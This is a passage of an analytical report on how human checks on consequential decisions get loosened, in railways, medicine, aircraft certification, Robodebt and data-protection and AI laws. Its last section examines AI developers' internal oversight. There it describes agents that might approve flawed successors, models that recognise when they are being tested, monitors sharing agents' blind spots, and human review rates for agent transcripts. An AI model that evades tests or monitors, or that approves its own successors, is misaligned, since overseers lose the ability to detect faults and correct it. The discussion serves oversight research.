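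These repeals formally loosened the rules, and their cause is clear because the railways argued openly about cost. Crews then shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (Eleventh Circuit, 2026). The Association of American Railroads' *Crew Size* attributes the reductions to union agreements and points out that safety improved over the same period.

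This is probably the best example of a loosening that did no measurable harm. The evidence is weak, though, partly because it comes from the railways. If better track and equipment had cut accidents by 60% while smaller crews raised them by 5%, the total would still have fallen by 58%, and nobody would have noticed the harm. The earlier figures are also weak evidence for the unions' case, because although accidents increased between 1964 and 1966, as crews shrank, the increase had begun before the cuts.

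Railways then began to cut crews from two people to one. In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The engineer had parked the train for the night without setting enough hand brakes. Canadian investigators could not conclude whether working alone had contributed to that mistake.

The American regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, has reversed its position twice since then. In 2016 it proposed a minimum crew of two. In 2019 it withdrew the proposal because it had no conclusive data on whether smaller crews were less safe, and it tried to override state crew laws. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency adopted a two-person rule in April 2024. More than 98.5% of some 13,500 public comments supported the rule. Reuters reports that unions had fought for it while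 railways were under scrutiny for a 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. That train had three people on board, and an overheated wheel bearing caused the accident.

The rule has many exceptions. Smaller railways that had already run trains with one person for at least two years may continue, and they may start new one-person services if they carry no hazardous materials. The largest railways need the agency's approval, which it gives if one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. The second person is therefore required only until the technology is good enough, which makes the rule different from a reservation.

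In August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the agency could act before it had statistics, because serious accidents are rare and waiting for enough of them would defeat the rule's purpose. It cited research on how crews share mental work, as well as first-hand accounts, including one of a conductor who climbed out onto the front of an engine to warn a child on the track.

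The dissenting judge objected that the Federal Railroad Administration had not identified a single accident caused by having one crew member instead of two. The agency cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of human-error accidents between 2013 and 2022, but it did not connect the rise to crew size. Nearly all the trains in question had at least two people, so the rise can hardly be evidence about one-person crews. The judge also faulted the agency's cost estimate of $6.6 million over ten years for leaving out the wages railways could have saved by cutting crews. The agency described the rule's benefits only in words because it lacked the data to put a value on them.

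*Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* (Curley, 2026) reported on 25 September that industry groups had asked the full court to rehear the case. The engineers' union, BLET, praised the Trump administration for defending a rule adopted under President Biden. A protection backed by an organised group can apparently survive a change of government, even when the evidence for it is thin.

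### Doctors and the companies that manage them

Many American states forbid corporations to practise medicine or employ doctors to do it for them. Health Capital Topics' *Oregon Bans Corporate Control of Physicians* traces this doctrine to the nineteenth century, when its supporters wanted to stop companies from exploiting doctors commercially and to protect medical judgment. Oregon's highest court applied it in 1947 in a case against an optical company. Licensing laws require a qualified person to make medical decisions, and the doctrine is also meant to prevent that person's employer from making those decisions for them.

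Running a practice became more expensive as insurers demanded more paperwork and doctors had to buy electronic record systems. Private equity firms, which buy businesses with investors' money and usually aim to sell them within a few years, saw a chance to combine small practices, cut their overheads and negotiate higher prices with insurers. Doctors close to retirement could sell their practices for a large sum. But in states with a strict doctrine, the firms could not own these practices.

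They bought a management company instead. Under what lawyers call the "friendly PC" (professional corporation) model, a doctor owns the medical practice on paper and signs a long contract with the management company, which supplies the premises, equipment, office staff and billing for a fee. Another agreement often restricts the doctor's right to sell the shares, and may let the company choose who buys them, so it can replace an owner who stops cooperating. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Oregon Enacts SB 951 Targeting MSO Influence and Healthcare Practitioner Noncompetes* describes such contracts as a way to align the two businesses while leaving clinical decisions to the practice.

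There is little doubt that this avoidance is deliberate. Oregon's legislature declared in its 2025 law that companies had "sought to circumvent the ban" (quoted in the National Law Review), and lawyers who advise investors openly describe the structure as a response to the doctrine.

It is much harder to show that managers have taken over medical decisions. In 2021 a group of emergency doctors sued the staffing company Envision in California, alleging that it controlled practices that doctors owned only in name. Envision went bankrupt in 2023 and left the state, and the case ended without a trial. If the allegations were true, doctors lost control in practice as well. But the contracts alone can't prove this, because a company may have the power to replace a doctor and never use it to influence how patients are treated.

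The evidence on prices is stronger. In a 2022 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Yashaswini Singh and colleagues compared 578 dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology practices that private equity firms had bought with similar practices that stayed independent. The amount insurers allowed for each claim rose by about 11% more at the acquired practices, which also saw more new patients. In the same year, Ambar La Forgia and colleagues found that payments for anaesthesia rose by 16.5% after a hospital or clinic contracted with a management company, and by 26% where private equity had invested in the company.

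In the best-known study of quality of care, Sneha Kannan, Joseph Bruch and Zirui Song found in 2023 that falls, infections and other complications acquired in hospital rose by about 25% at 51 hospitals after private equity firms bought them, compared with similar hospitals. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, possibly because the hospitals treated younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere. The study bears only indirectly on the doctrine, because a hospital is a different business from a skin clinic and many states let hospitals employ doctors.

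These studies compare practices and hospitals before and after a change of ownership or management. They don't compare states that enforce the ban with states that don't, so they can't show how much of the increase a stricter ban would have prevented. A larger practice can also charge insurers more because it has more bargaining power, so doctors who merged their own practices without an outside investor might have raised prices too.

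Management companies have a reasonable defence. Many doctors would rather pay someone else to run payroll, which they weren't trained to do. Outside money can buy equipment and keep a struggling practice open, and doctors who own their practices have a financial interest in ordering more treatment, just as outside investors do. The doctrine has also protected doctors' incomes. In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the American Medical Association to stop enforcing ethical rules that restricted doctors' business arrangements with outsiders, because the commission considered those rules a restraint on competition.

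Oregon tried to close the gap with Senate Bill 951, which the governor signed on 9 June 2025. It bars most people who own, run or work for a management company from controlling the practice that company manages. The company may not exercise effective control over matters such as hiring doctors or setting their schedules and clinical staffing levels. The law also restricts contracts that stop doctors from moving to a competitor, which should make objecting to a manager's instruction less risky.

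The restrictions on management companies have applied to new arrangements since January 2026, but according to Reed Smith's *New Oregon Law Targets MSO Involvement in Medical Practices*, existing ones have until January 2029 to comply. Companies can use that time to separate the businesses or to find new workarounds. It is too early to know whether prices or care will change. The law does at least regulate the powers a manager may hold, and not just who owns the shares, and those powers were what mattered in the friendly PC model.

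### Aircraft approvals and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner may not carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified that its design meets safety standards. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, so for decades it has appointed some of the manufacturers' employees to make technical findings on its behalf. Under the older arrangement, the FAA chose each representative and dealt with them directly.

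A 2005 rule let the FAA authorise a whole company to select and manage the employees who would act for the agency. Boeing received this authorisation in 2009. The people who approved its designs for the government now answered mainly to Boeing managers, who were also responsible for delivering aircraft. In October 2018, Congress pressed the FAA to delegate more, just over three weeks before the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

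The commercial pressure on Boeing is unusually well documented. In December 2010 its rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling short-haul aircraft. American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy Airbus aircraft in July 2011, and within weeks Boeing launched its own update, the 737 MAX. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the new one without expensive simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training proved necessary.

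The FAA at first delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, or about a third. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down without pilot input. It relied on one sensor at a time, could activate repeatedly, and did not appear in the pilots' manual. During development, Boeing gave it much more power over the aircraft at low speeds, but key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months.

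The House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that cost and schedule pressure had affected the safety of the programme and that Boeing's representatives had a conflict of interest. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that the company had told the FAA about the test.

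In 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently, and found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. The protection was first loosened formally, when the rules gave companies more control over the people doing the approving. It was then lost in practice, because FAA officials still signed the certificate but could not properly assess part of what they were certifying.

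Boeing also influenced decisions that the FAA had not delegated. FAA officials decided how much training pilots would need, but they did so without all the facts. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials about MCAS. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

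Defenders of delegation argue that the government could not do without it. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and had contributed to safety, though it recommended improvements. Airline travel had become far safer during the decades when manufacturers' employees approved most technical details, and much of that delegation was apparently harmless. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that the FAA gave up direct contact with the people it relied on and delegated approval of new and dangerous features along with routine ones.

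Congress accepted roughly this criticism in December 2020. Its reform law keeps delegation but requires the FAA to approve each company representative individually and to assign its own specialists to advise them. Managers who interfere with a representative's work face civil penalties. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems that can take control from the pilot.

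The law did not quickly change how Boeing worked. In February 2024, shortly after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, an expert group created by the law reported that Boeing's structure still allowed managers to retaliate against representatives. The FAA had meanwhile taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, despite the 346 deaths, it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks.

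### Australia's Robodebt

Unemployed people and students in Australia had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the welfare department reduced their benefits accordingly. Each year it compared these reports with the tax office's records of annual income. A mismatch could mean that someone had been overpaid but didn't prove it, so officers selected about 20,000 cases a year and checked them, often by asking employers for pay records.

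No statute required a person to make this check, and social security law allowed the department to use computers for decisions. But the law did require the department to calculate benefits from what people had earned in each fortnight, and the department relied on its officers' work to do that. Because the human check was an administrative practice, it was easier to remove than a duty written into an act.

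The pressure came from the government's promise to reduce welfare spending. In its May 2015 budget, the government announced savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from stricter checks on welfare payments. The department could not save that much while officers examined each case, so it had software send the notices and made recipients explain the mismatch. If someone did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes several years old, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year. By late 2016 the department was starting up to 20,000 reviews a week, about as many as it had previously done in a year.

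Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income changes during the year. Suppose someone is unemployed and on benefits for 13 fortnights, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate that they had A$1,000 a fortnight in undeclared income while on benefits, and would issue a demand for repayment even though every report had been correct. An officer with the payslips would have seen the mistake immediately.

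In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. When the court approved a settlement with the recipients in 2021, it said the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. It agreed to repay or cancel the debts and to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

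The Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the law, but that the 2015 proposal to ministers indicated that no new legislation was needed. It heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. The scheme was meant to save several billion dollars, but it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million.

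Robodebt therefore removed the protection in practice. Parliament never changed the duty to establish what people had earned, but the department removed the officers who had done that work. The effect of budget targets is also well established, because the government published the savings it expected and the commission traced how officials designed the scheme to deliver them. What individual ministers and officials knew is less clear. Several denied having understood that the scheme was unlawful, though the commission rejected some of their evidence.

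Ministers also argued that earlier governments had used averaging. This was partly true, since officers had sometimes used it before 2015. Some recipients really had been overpaid, and a government is entitled to recover that money. The strongest argument against blaming automation is that the rule itself was unlawful. An officer told to average incomes would have produced the same false debts, only more slowly. Restoring human review would have helped only if the reviewer could obtain the payslips and refuse to issue a debt without them. The mortgage companies' robo-signers and Cigna's reviewers had little chance to do the same with their files.

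People who asked for human review sometimes got a correct answer. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. His rulings therefore freed only the few recipients who had appealed from their debts, and the department continued to average other people's incomes for more than two years.

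## How do legislatures loosen these rules?

The department behind Robodebt removed its human check without changing the law. Legislators who loosen a rule have to publish the new text, and they usually give reasons. In 2025 and 2026, politicians in Britain, the EU and the United States tried to loosen rules on automated decisions. Most cited economic growth, clearer law or the cost to small firms. They used different methods, which left people with different amounts of protection, and some attempts failed.

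### Britain reverses the default

Until February 2026, British law had much the same rule as Article 22 of the GDPR, with the same exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with four new articles. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

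For automated decisions that use most kinds of data, an organisation in Britain may now rely on other legal grounds, including its "legitimate interests", meaning its own purposes where the person's interests do not outweigh them. It must tell people about the automated decision, let them make their case and contest the result, and offer meaningful human intervention. Human review on request has therefore largely replaced Britain's earlier rule, which reserved these decisions for humans, with exceptions.

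The act changes little for many loan applicants, because the contract exception already let lenders refuse them by software alone. It matters more where there is no contract or consent. For example, a company that screens tenants for landlords may have no contract with the tenants, so it would have struggled to justify rejecting them by software alone. It can now try to rely on its legitimate interests.

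The old restrictions still apply to sensitive data, which the law calls "special category" data. Software alone may not make a significant decision using such data unless the person explicitly consents or the organisation meets strict public-interest conditions. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* gives the examples of health insurance underwriting and absence monitoring that reveals an employee's illness. An organisation also cannot base a solely automated decision on the act's new "recognised" legitimate interests, which are listed purposes it may pursue without weighing them against the person's interests.

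The government promoted the change because it considered the old rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation and make businesses more efficient. Automated decisions can also be faster and more consistent. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, opposed the change because it weakened people's protection and left them to challenge bad decisions afterwards. That objection is strongest where few people challenge decisions. Cigna expected its patients to appeal about 5% of the time. If people asked for human review at that rate, a company that rejected 10,000 people would have to review only 500 of them.

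Ministers can loosen or tighten the rules further without a new act. Travers Smith notes that they may specify by regulation which decisions count as significant, and vary or add to the safeguards. This could help ministers update the rules for new uses of software, but it also makes the protection depend more on who is in government.

British companies with customers in the EU still have to follow the stricter European rule there. They can run two systems or apply the stricter rule everywhere. If a second system costs more than it saves, some will keep the old protection for British customers even though the law no longer requires it.

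### The EU's attempt to reword Article 22

The European Commission had less success with the EU's version. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package was pitched as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), the package followed reports on the European economy by former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* quotes "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness" as the stated reason for allowing broader use of personal data.

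The Commission gave a narrower reason for changing Article 22, which was legal certainty. Its proposed wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft by the national governments' negotiators. The Commission wanted to replace the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if it met one of the existing conditions. It also wanted the contract exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

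The first change, from "forbidden unless" to "allowed only if", left the same decisions permitted, and contract, law and consent remained the only grounds. The new wording could still affect doubtful cases. Judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the EU Court of Justice had called Article 22 a prohibition in principle in the SCHUFA case.

The second change would have made more difference. Suppose an employer has always had its staff sort 5,000 job applications a year. On a strict reading of "necessary", the employer can't use the contract exception to let software reject applicants, because people can evidently do the work. Under the Commission's wording, the fact that people can do the work would no longer rule out the exception. Rejected applicants could still ask for a person to intervene, but nobody would have to look at the other applications.

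EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argues in *Beyond Simplification* that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. It also disputes that the package helps small firms, arguing that companies with large data operations would gain more and that small firms mostly need clear rules and practical guidance. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also objects to moving away from a general ban in its *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026).

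The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb criticized the Commission for choosing a fast-track procedure and carrying out no fundamental rights assessment. The Commission had presented the package as a set of minor technical changes. That description fits a common form for reporting data breaches much better than it fits the change to the contract exception.

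In February 2026, Cyprus, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, circulated a draft that deleted the whole amendment to Article 22. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and advised governments not to reopen the question. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, EDRi credited civil society, academics and data protection authorities with the retreat, but still wanted the EU to reject the entire package.

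The amendment came back in April in a weaker form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the second draft, says that several governments had asked to keep the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The Commission's point about contracts moved to a non-binding recital, under which an organisation would not have to show that only software could make the decision. The negotiators had also considered a joint opinion from the EU's data protection authorities, so national governments and regulators probably had at least as much influence as the campaigners who claimed the credit.

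Supporters of the original proposal were disappointed. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's retreat a step in completely the wrong direction. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, considered the clarification about contracts the most useful part of the Article 22 proposal and regretted that the May draft kept it only in the recital. That draft would also have the European Data Protection Board specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. Barczentewicz objected that the board's strict readings of the GDPR had made reform necessary. The same arrangement is reassuring for someone who wants to keep these decisions with people, because the board is unlikely to use the recital to excuse widespread automation.

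On 21 October 2026, the national governments agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU described in *Digital rulebook* (2026) as a simplification of data protection, privacy and cybersecurity rules. Neither White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists Article 22 among the main changes. This is consistent with the governments having kept the milder approach of May, but does not prove it.

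The resistance has been effective so far, but the European Parliament has yet to adopt its position, and Parliament, the Council and the Commission must then negotiate the final law. According to noyb, most members of the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing ones. Far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals too.

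A deleted provision can return quickly, as happened in another part of the package. The Commission had proposed an article allowing companies to claim a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop and run AI. According to European Law Blog, the Council's negotiators demoted it to a recital in May and restored it as an article in September, after Ireland had taken over the chair. Governments or members of Parliament could still restore the contract exception too.

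### The EU postpones the AI Act's duties

The Commission split the AI Act changes from the rest of the Digital Omnibus, and they passed much faster. The act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 in fields such as recruitment, credit and policing, but will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date moves by a year to 2 August 2028. The Council adopted the changes on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the original August 2026 deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

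In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, had called for a two-year pause. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the official reason, that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made complying with the act harder than expected. This argument is reasonable, because a company that designs its controls before the standards exist may have to rebuild them afterwards, and a small company can least afford to do the work twice. The Parliament Magazine op-ed *Ireland's digital moment* also credits the deal with "genuine relief" for smaller firms, through simpler documentation and easier access to supervised testing schemes.

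In response to the general case for simplification, EDRi says the EU should support regulators, clarify existing duties and improve enforcement. For the AI Act, that would mean finishing the standards sooner. But in the summer of 2026 it was too late to finish them before the deadline, so the argument is a better criticism of how the EU prepared than of the delay.

Postponement leaves the text of Article 14 intact, but people affected in the meantime lose its protection, including the requirement that two people confirm a biometric match. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to solely automated decisions, but it does not help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after a quick look at a misleading score. Properly designed oversight might have made a difference in that situation.

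The deal also made a change that has no end date. The original act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for each employee. A reviewer who can't interpret a system's output is poorly placed to overrule it, so this small change could affect human oversight for longer than the delay does.

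### Colorado qualifies the right to human review

A law that is postponed can be replaced before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it, worrying that its complicated requirements would hold back the industry. In 2025 they moved its start date from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it.

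Neither the 2024 act nor its replacement reserved a decision for people. Under the 2024 act, someone who received an unfavourable decision could appeal, and the appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible", unless the delay would harm the person. The replacement offers human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The new qualification gives companies much more room to avoid human review. Review is nearly always technically feasible, since a company can hire someone to read the file. Whether it is commercially reasonable depends on what it costs and what is at stake. Spending $10 to review a refused mortgage seems plainly reasonable, but a company that earns $5 from each small loan could argue that a $10 review is not.

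American courts often judge whether conduct is commercially reasonable partly by what others in the same trade do. If they take that approach here, the right could weaken without further change to the law. Once most lenders stopped offering careful review, each could cite the others as evidence that offering it was unreasonable. The attorney general or the courts could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of review regardless of what competitors do.

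Technology companies and business groups had pressed for changes to the original act, arguing that its duties were vague and that small firms would struggle with the cost. Consumer and labour groups replied that companies should pay to check software that affects who gets a job or a home. Both arguments have some merit. A start-up with four employees can't run the same appeals department as a bank, but legislators could have dealt with that by exempting very small firms. A test of commercial reasonableness instead lets every company argue against providing a reviewer, even if it can easily afford one.

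Supporters of the replacement can answer that a qualified right is better than a stronger one that never takes effect, and they are right if the alternative was repeal. But legislators had already postponed the act by several months, which gave its opponents another session to rewrite it before anyone had used it.

### Federal pressure on the states

While Colorado was reconsidering its act, the federal government was trying to stop states from setting their own AI rules. In December 2025, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

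The order's main argument was that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and would weaken the United States in its competition with other countries. It criticised Colorado's act by name, claiming that the ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI systems to produce false results. Technology companies had lobbied for a single national standard. The argument about differing rules is sound, but a national law requiring human review everywhere could also solve that problem, and the order did not propose such a law.

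Opponents, including governors and attorneys general from both parties, replied that states had to protect their residents while there was no comparable federal law, and that a president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order. In July 2025, the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Without help from Congress, the federal government had to persuade judges that particular state laws were unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law.

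In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unequal effects on different groups while exempting uses of AI meant to increase diversity.

Colorado replaced the act the following month. At most, the threat of losing in court probably made legislators quicker to give up the old act. Polis had wanted revisions since 2024, and legislators had already postponed the act before Trump signed his order. The lawsuit also doesn't explain why they chose the words "commercially reasonable", because the department's argument concerned discrimination, not human review.

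### A narrower law that still adds protection

California later passed a new protection despite the executive order. Its legislature had first approved a No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, in 2025, with the state labour federation's support. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. It covered independent contractors as well as employees. This mattered because many people managed by software, such as delivery drivers, are contractors. Employers would also have had to give workers written notice before using automated systems for many employment decisions.

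Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill as broad and costly, including for small employers. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He agreed that some uses of the technology needed limits but objected that the bill would require notices even for harmless tools. He also pointed to the state's new privacy regulations, which already addressed some of the same issues. His objection to the notices is fair for software that only arranges shifts but weaker for software that scores workers for dismissal, because a worker who doesn't know about the score has little chance of correcting it.

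In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, a reduced version of the vetoed bill. It protects workers less than the vetoed bill would have, but more than California's previous law did, because managers there may no longer leave a dismissal entirely to software. Counting only the provisions dropped between the two bills would wrongly classify this as erosion.

The outcome also fits Olson's argument about organised groups. Unions could bring the bill back a year after the veto, while people rejected by a British tenant-screening company are unlikely ever to meet.

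The effect of SB 947 will depend partly on the phrase "primarily relies", which the bill does not define. SB 7 used a similar idea to require a human reviewer to gather other relevant information whenever an employer relied primarily on software. This wording is meant to cover employers who add a token human step to avoid the ban on relying "solely" on a machine. The European Parliament tried the same approach in its 2014 text for the GDPR.

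Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer for low productivity, and a manager reads the packer's file for five minutes before agreeing. The employer could say that it relied primarily on the manager's judgment. The packer could reply that the file contained little except the software's measurements. A court might decide by asking whether the manager would have dismissed the packer without the recommendation, but the packer would need the employer's records to show that the manager would not have.

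## Do AI developers keep their own key decisions in human hands?

A company that builds advanced AI decides when to start a large training run, which ties up a great deal of computing power, and when to release the resulting model, often to its own staff before the public. It also decides how closely to monitor the AI agents that work on its systems and when to shut one down. People still make the most consequential of these decisions. Whether that continues depends mostly on company policy, which executives can change without legislative approval.

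A bad decision of this kind could be hard to reverse. Suppose an agent that doesn't reliably pursue its developer's goals could approve its own successor. It might approve a model with the same fault, and that model might then help build the next one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 report by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, calls this a "misalignment cycle". Tests may not reveal the fault, because models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

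### Doing the work, reviewing it and deciding

Apollo divides the automation of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what happens next. Companies have automated much of the work and most of the review, but much less of the deciding. They expect to automate the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this figure uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement. More than 90% of Anthropic's research was at level 3 or above, and none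 of the work it measured had reached level 5. Anthropic made the estimate from internal records, including Slack messages, so its accuracy depends partly on what employees wrote down.

A person therefore still approves the results of work that Claude leads, but no longer has to make the smaller decisions along the way. Those decisions can be very important, as in the trial where specialists chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time.

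Apollo further divides decisions into those that set the direction of research and those that authorise costly or dangerous steps. Agents have begun to set some of that direction. In one Anthropic project, they designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to choose the overall direction. Authorisation remains with people, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. But agents now help to write the safety tests and summarise the results, so the executives who approve a release may be relying on evidence that AI selected.

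### Fifty transcripts a week

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks each action before an agent carries it out, and Mint reports that the software blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person.

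People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calculates from Anthropic's figures that people read at most about one in a million of all the transcripts on the platform. OpenAI's reporting implies a higher share for its coding agents, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, but the companies count different things.

The platform produces at least 50 million transcripts every week. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take over 200,000 full-time staff, while reading only the flagged ones would take about 420. A large company could afford that, though it would be expensive, so the figure of 50 partly reflects how much Anthropic chooses to spend on human review. That choice may be sensible if the software is good at picking out the serious cases. However, the monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, and neither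 Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a thorough test of its human reviewers.

Reviewing an agent's transcripts is a form of oversight, but it does not reserve decisions for humans, because the agent has usually acted before anyone reads them. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which its software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, they would need almost two years to read 5,000, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

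Apollo includes shutdowns among the decisions that companies might reserve for people. But if only a person could stop an agent, it would keep working until somebody acted. A safer rule would let software stop the agent and require a person to decide whether to restart it. A faulty monitor would sometimes interrupt useful work, but people could correct that mistake more easily than they could undo the harm a dangerous agent had done.

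### Google's 88%

Google's figures suggest that people play a larger part in its research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research overall, and that people were still involved in the parts AI had begun to automate. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* reports that about 88% of code changes in September still needed a person to steer the work or contribute directly.

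The other 11.9% were changes staff had handed entirely to an agent, up from 7.5% in April. People checked all changes before release, according to the technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Two measurements aren't enough to tell how quickly the share will grow. If it keeps rising by 4.4 percentage points every five months, it will reach half in more than three and a half years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, it will get there in about 16 months.

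Google's 11.9% and Anthropic's 26% are not directly comparable, because Google counted code changes, while Anthropic estimated shares of all its research work, including tasks that a person supervised. Neither figure shows who authorises a release. A company could have people write all the code and let software decide when to publish the model, or the reverse.

Google's finding that AI had not accelerated its research is also weaker than it sounds. It relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. The company's index of model quality had risen about 30% faster since April than before. That difference was not statistically significant, but a real change could easily go undetected in a few months of data.

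In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, attributed part of the company's recent progress to AI's help in building its successors. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026), agents now directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run experiments on their own, and Google expects their share to grow. This transfers some decisions to the agents, because whoever controls the computing power decides which ideas the company tests. Researchers still set the goals and decide which results are worth building on.

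### Which decisions have companies promised to keep?

Apollo found it unclear which decisions AI companies have committed to keep in human hands. A company could have people make these decisions for now without promising to continue once AI becomes better at them. In a filing on 2 November 2026 for its planned public share offering, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI does more of its research. It has not said which decisions.

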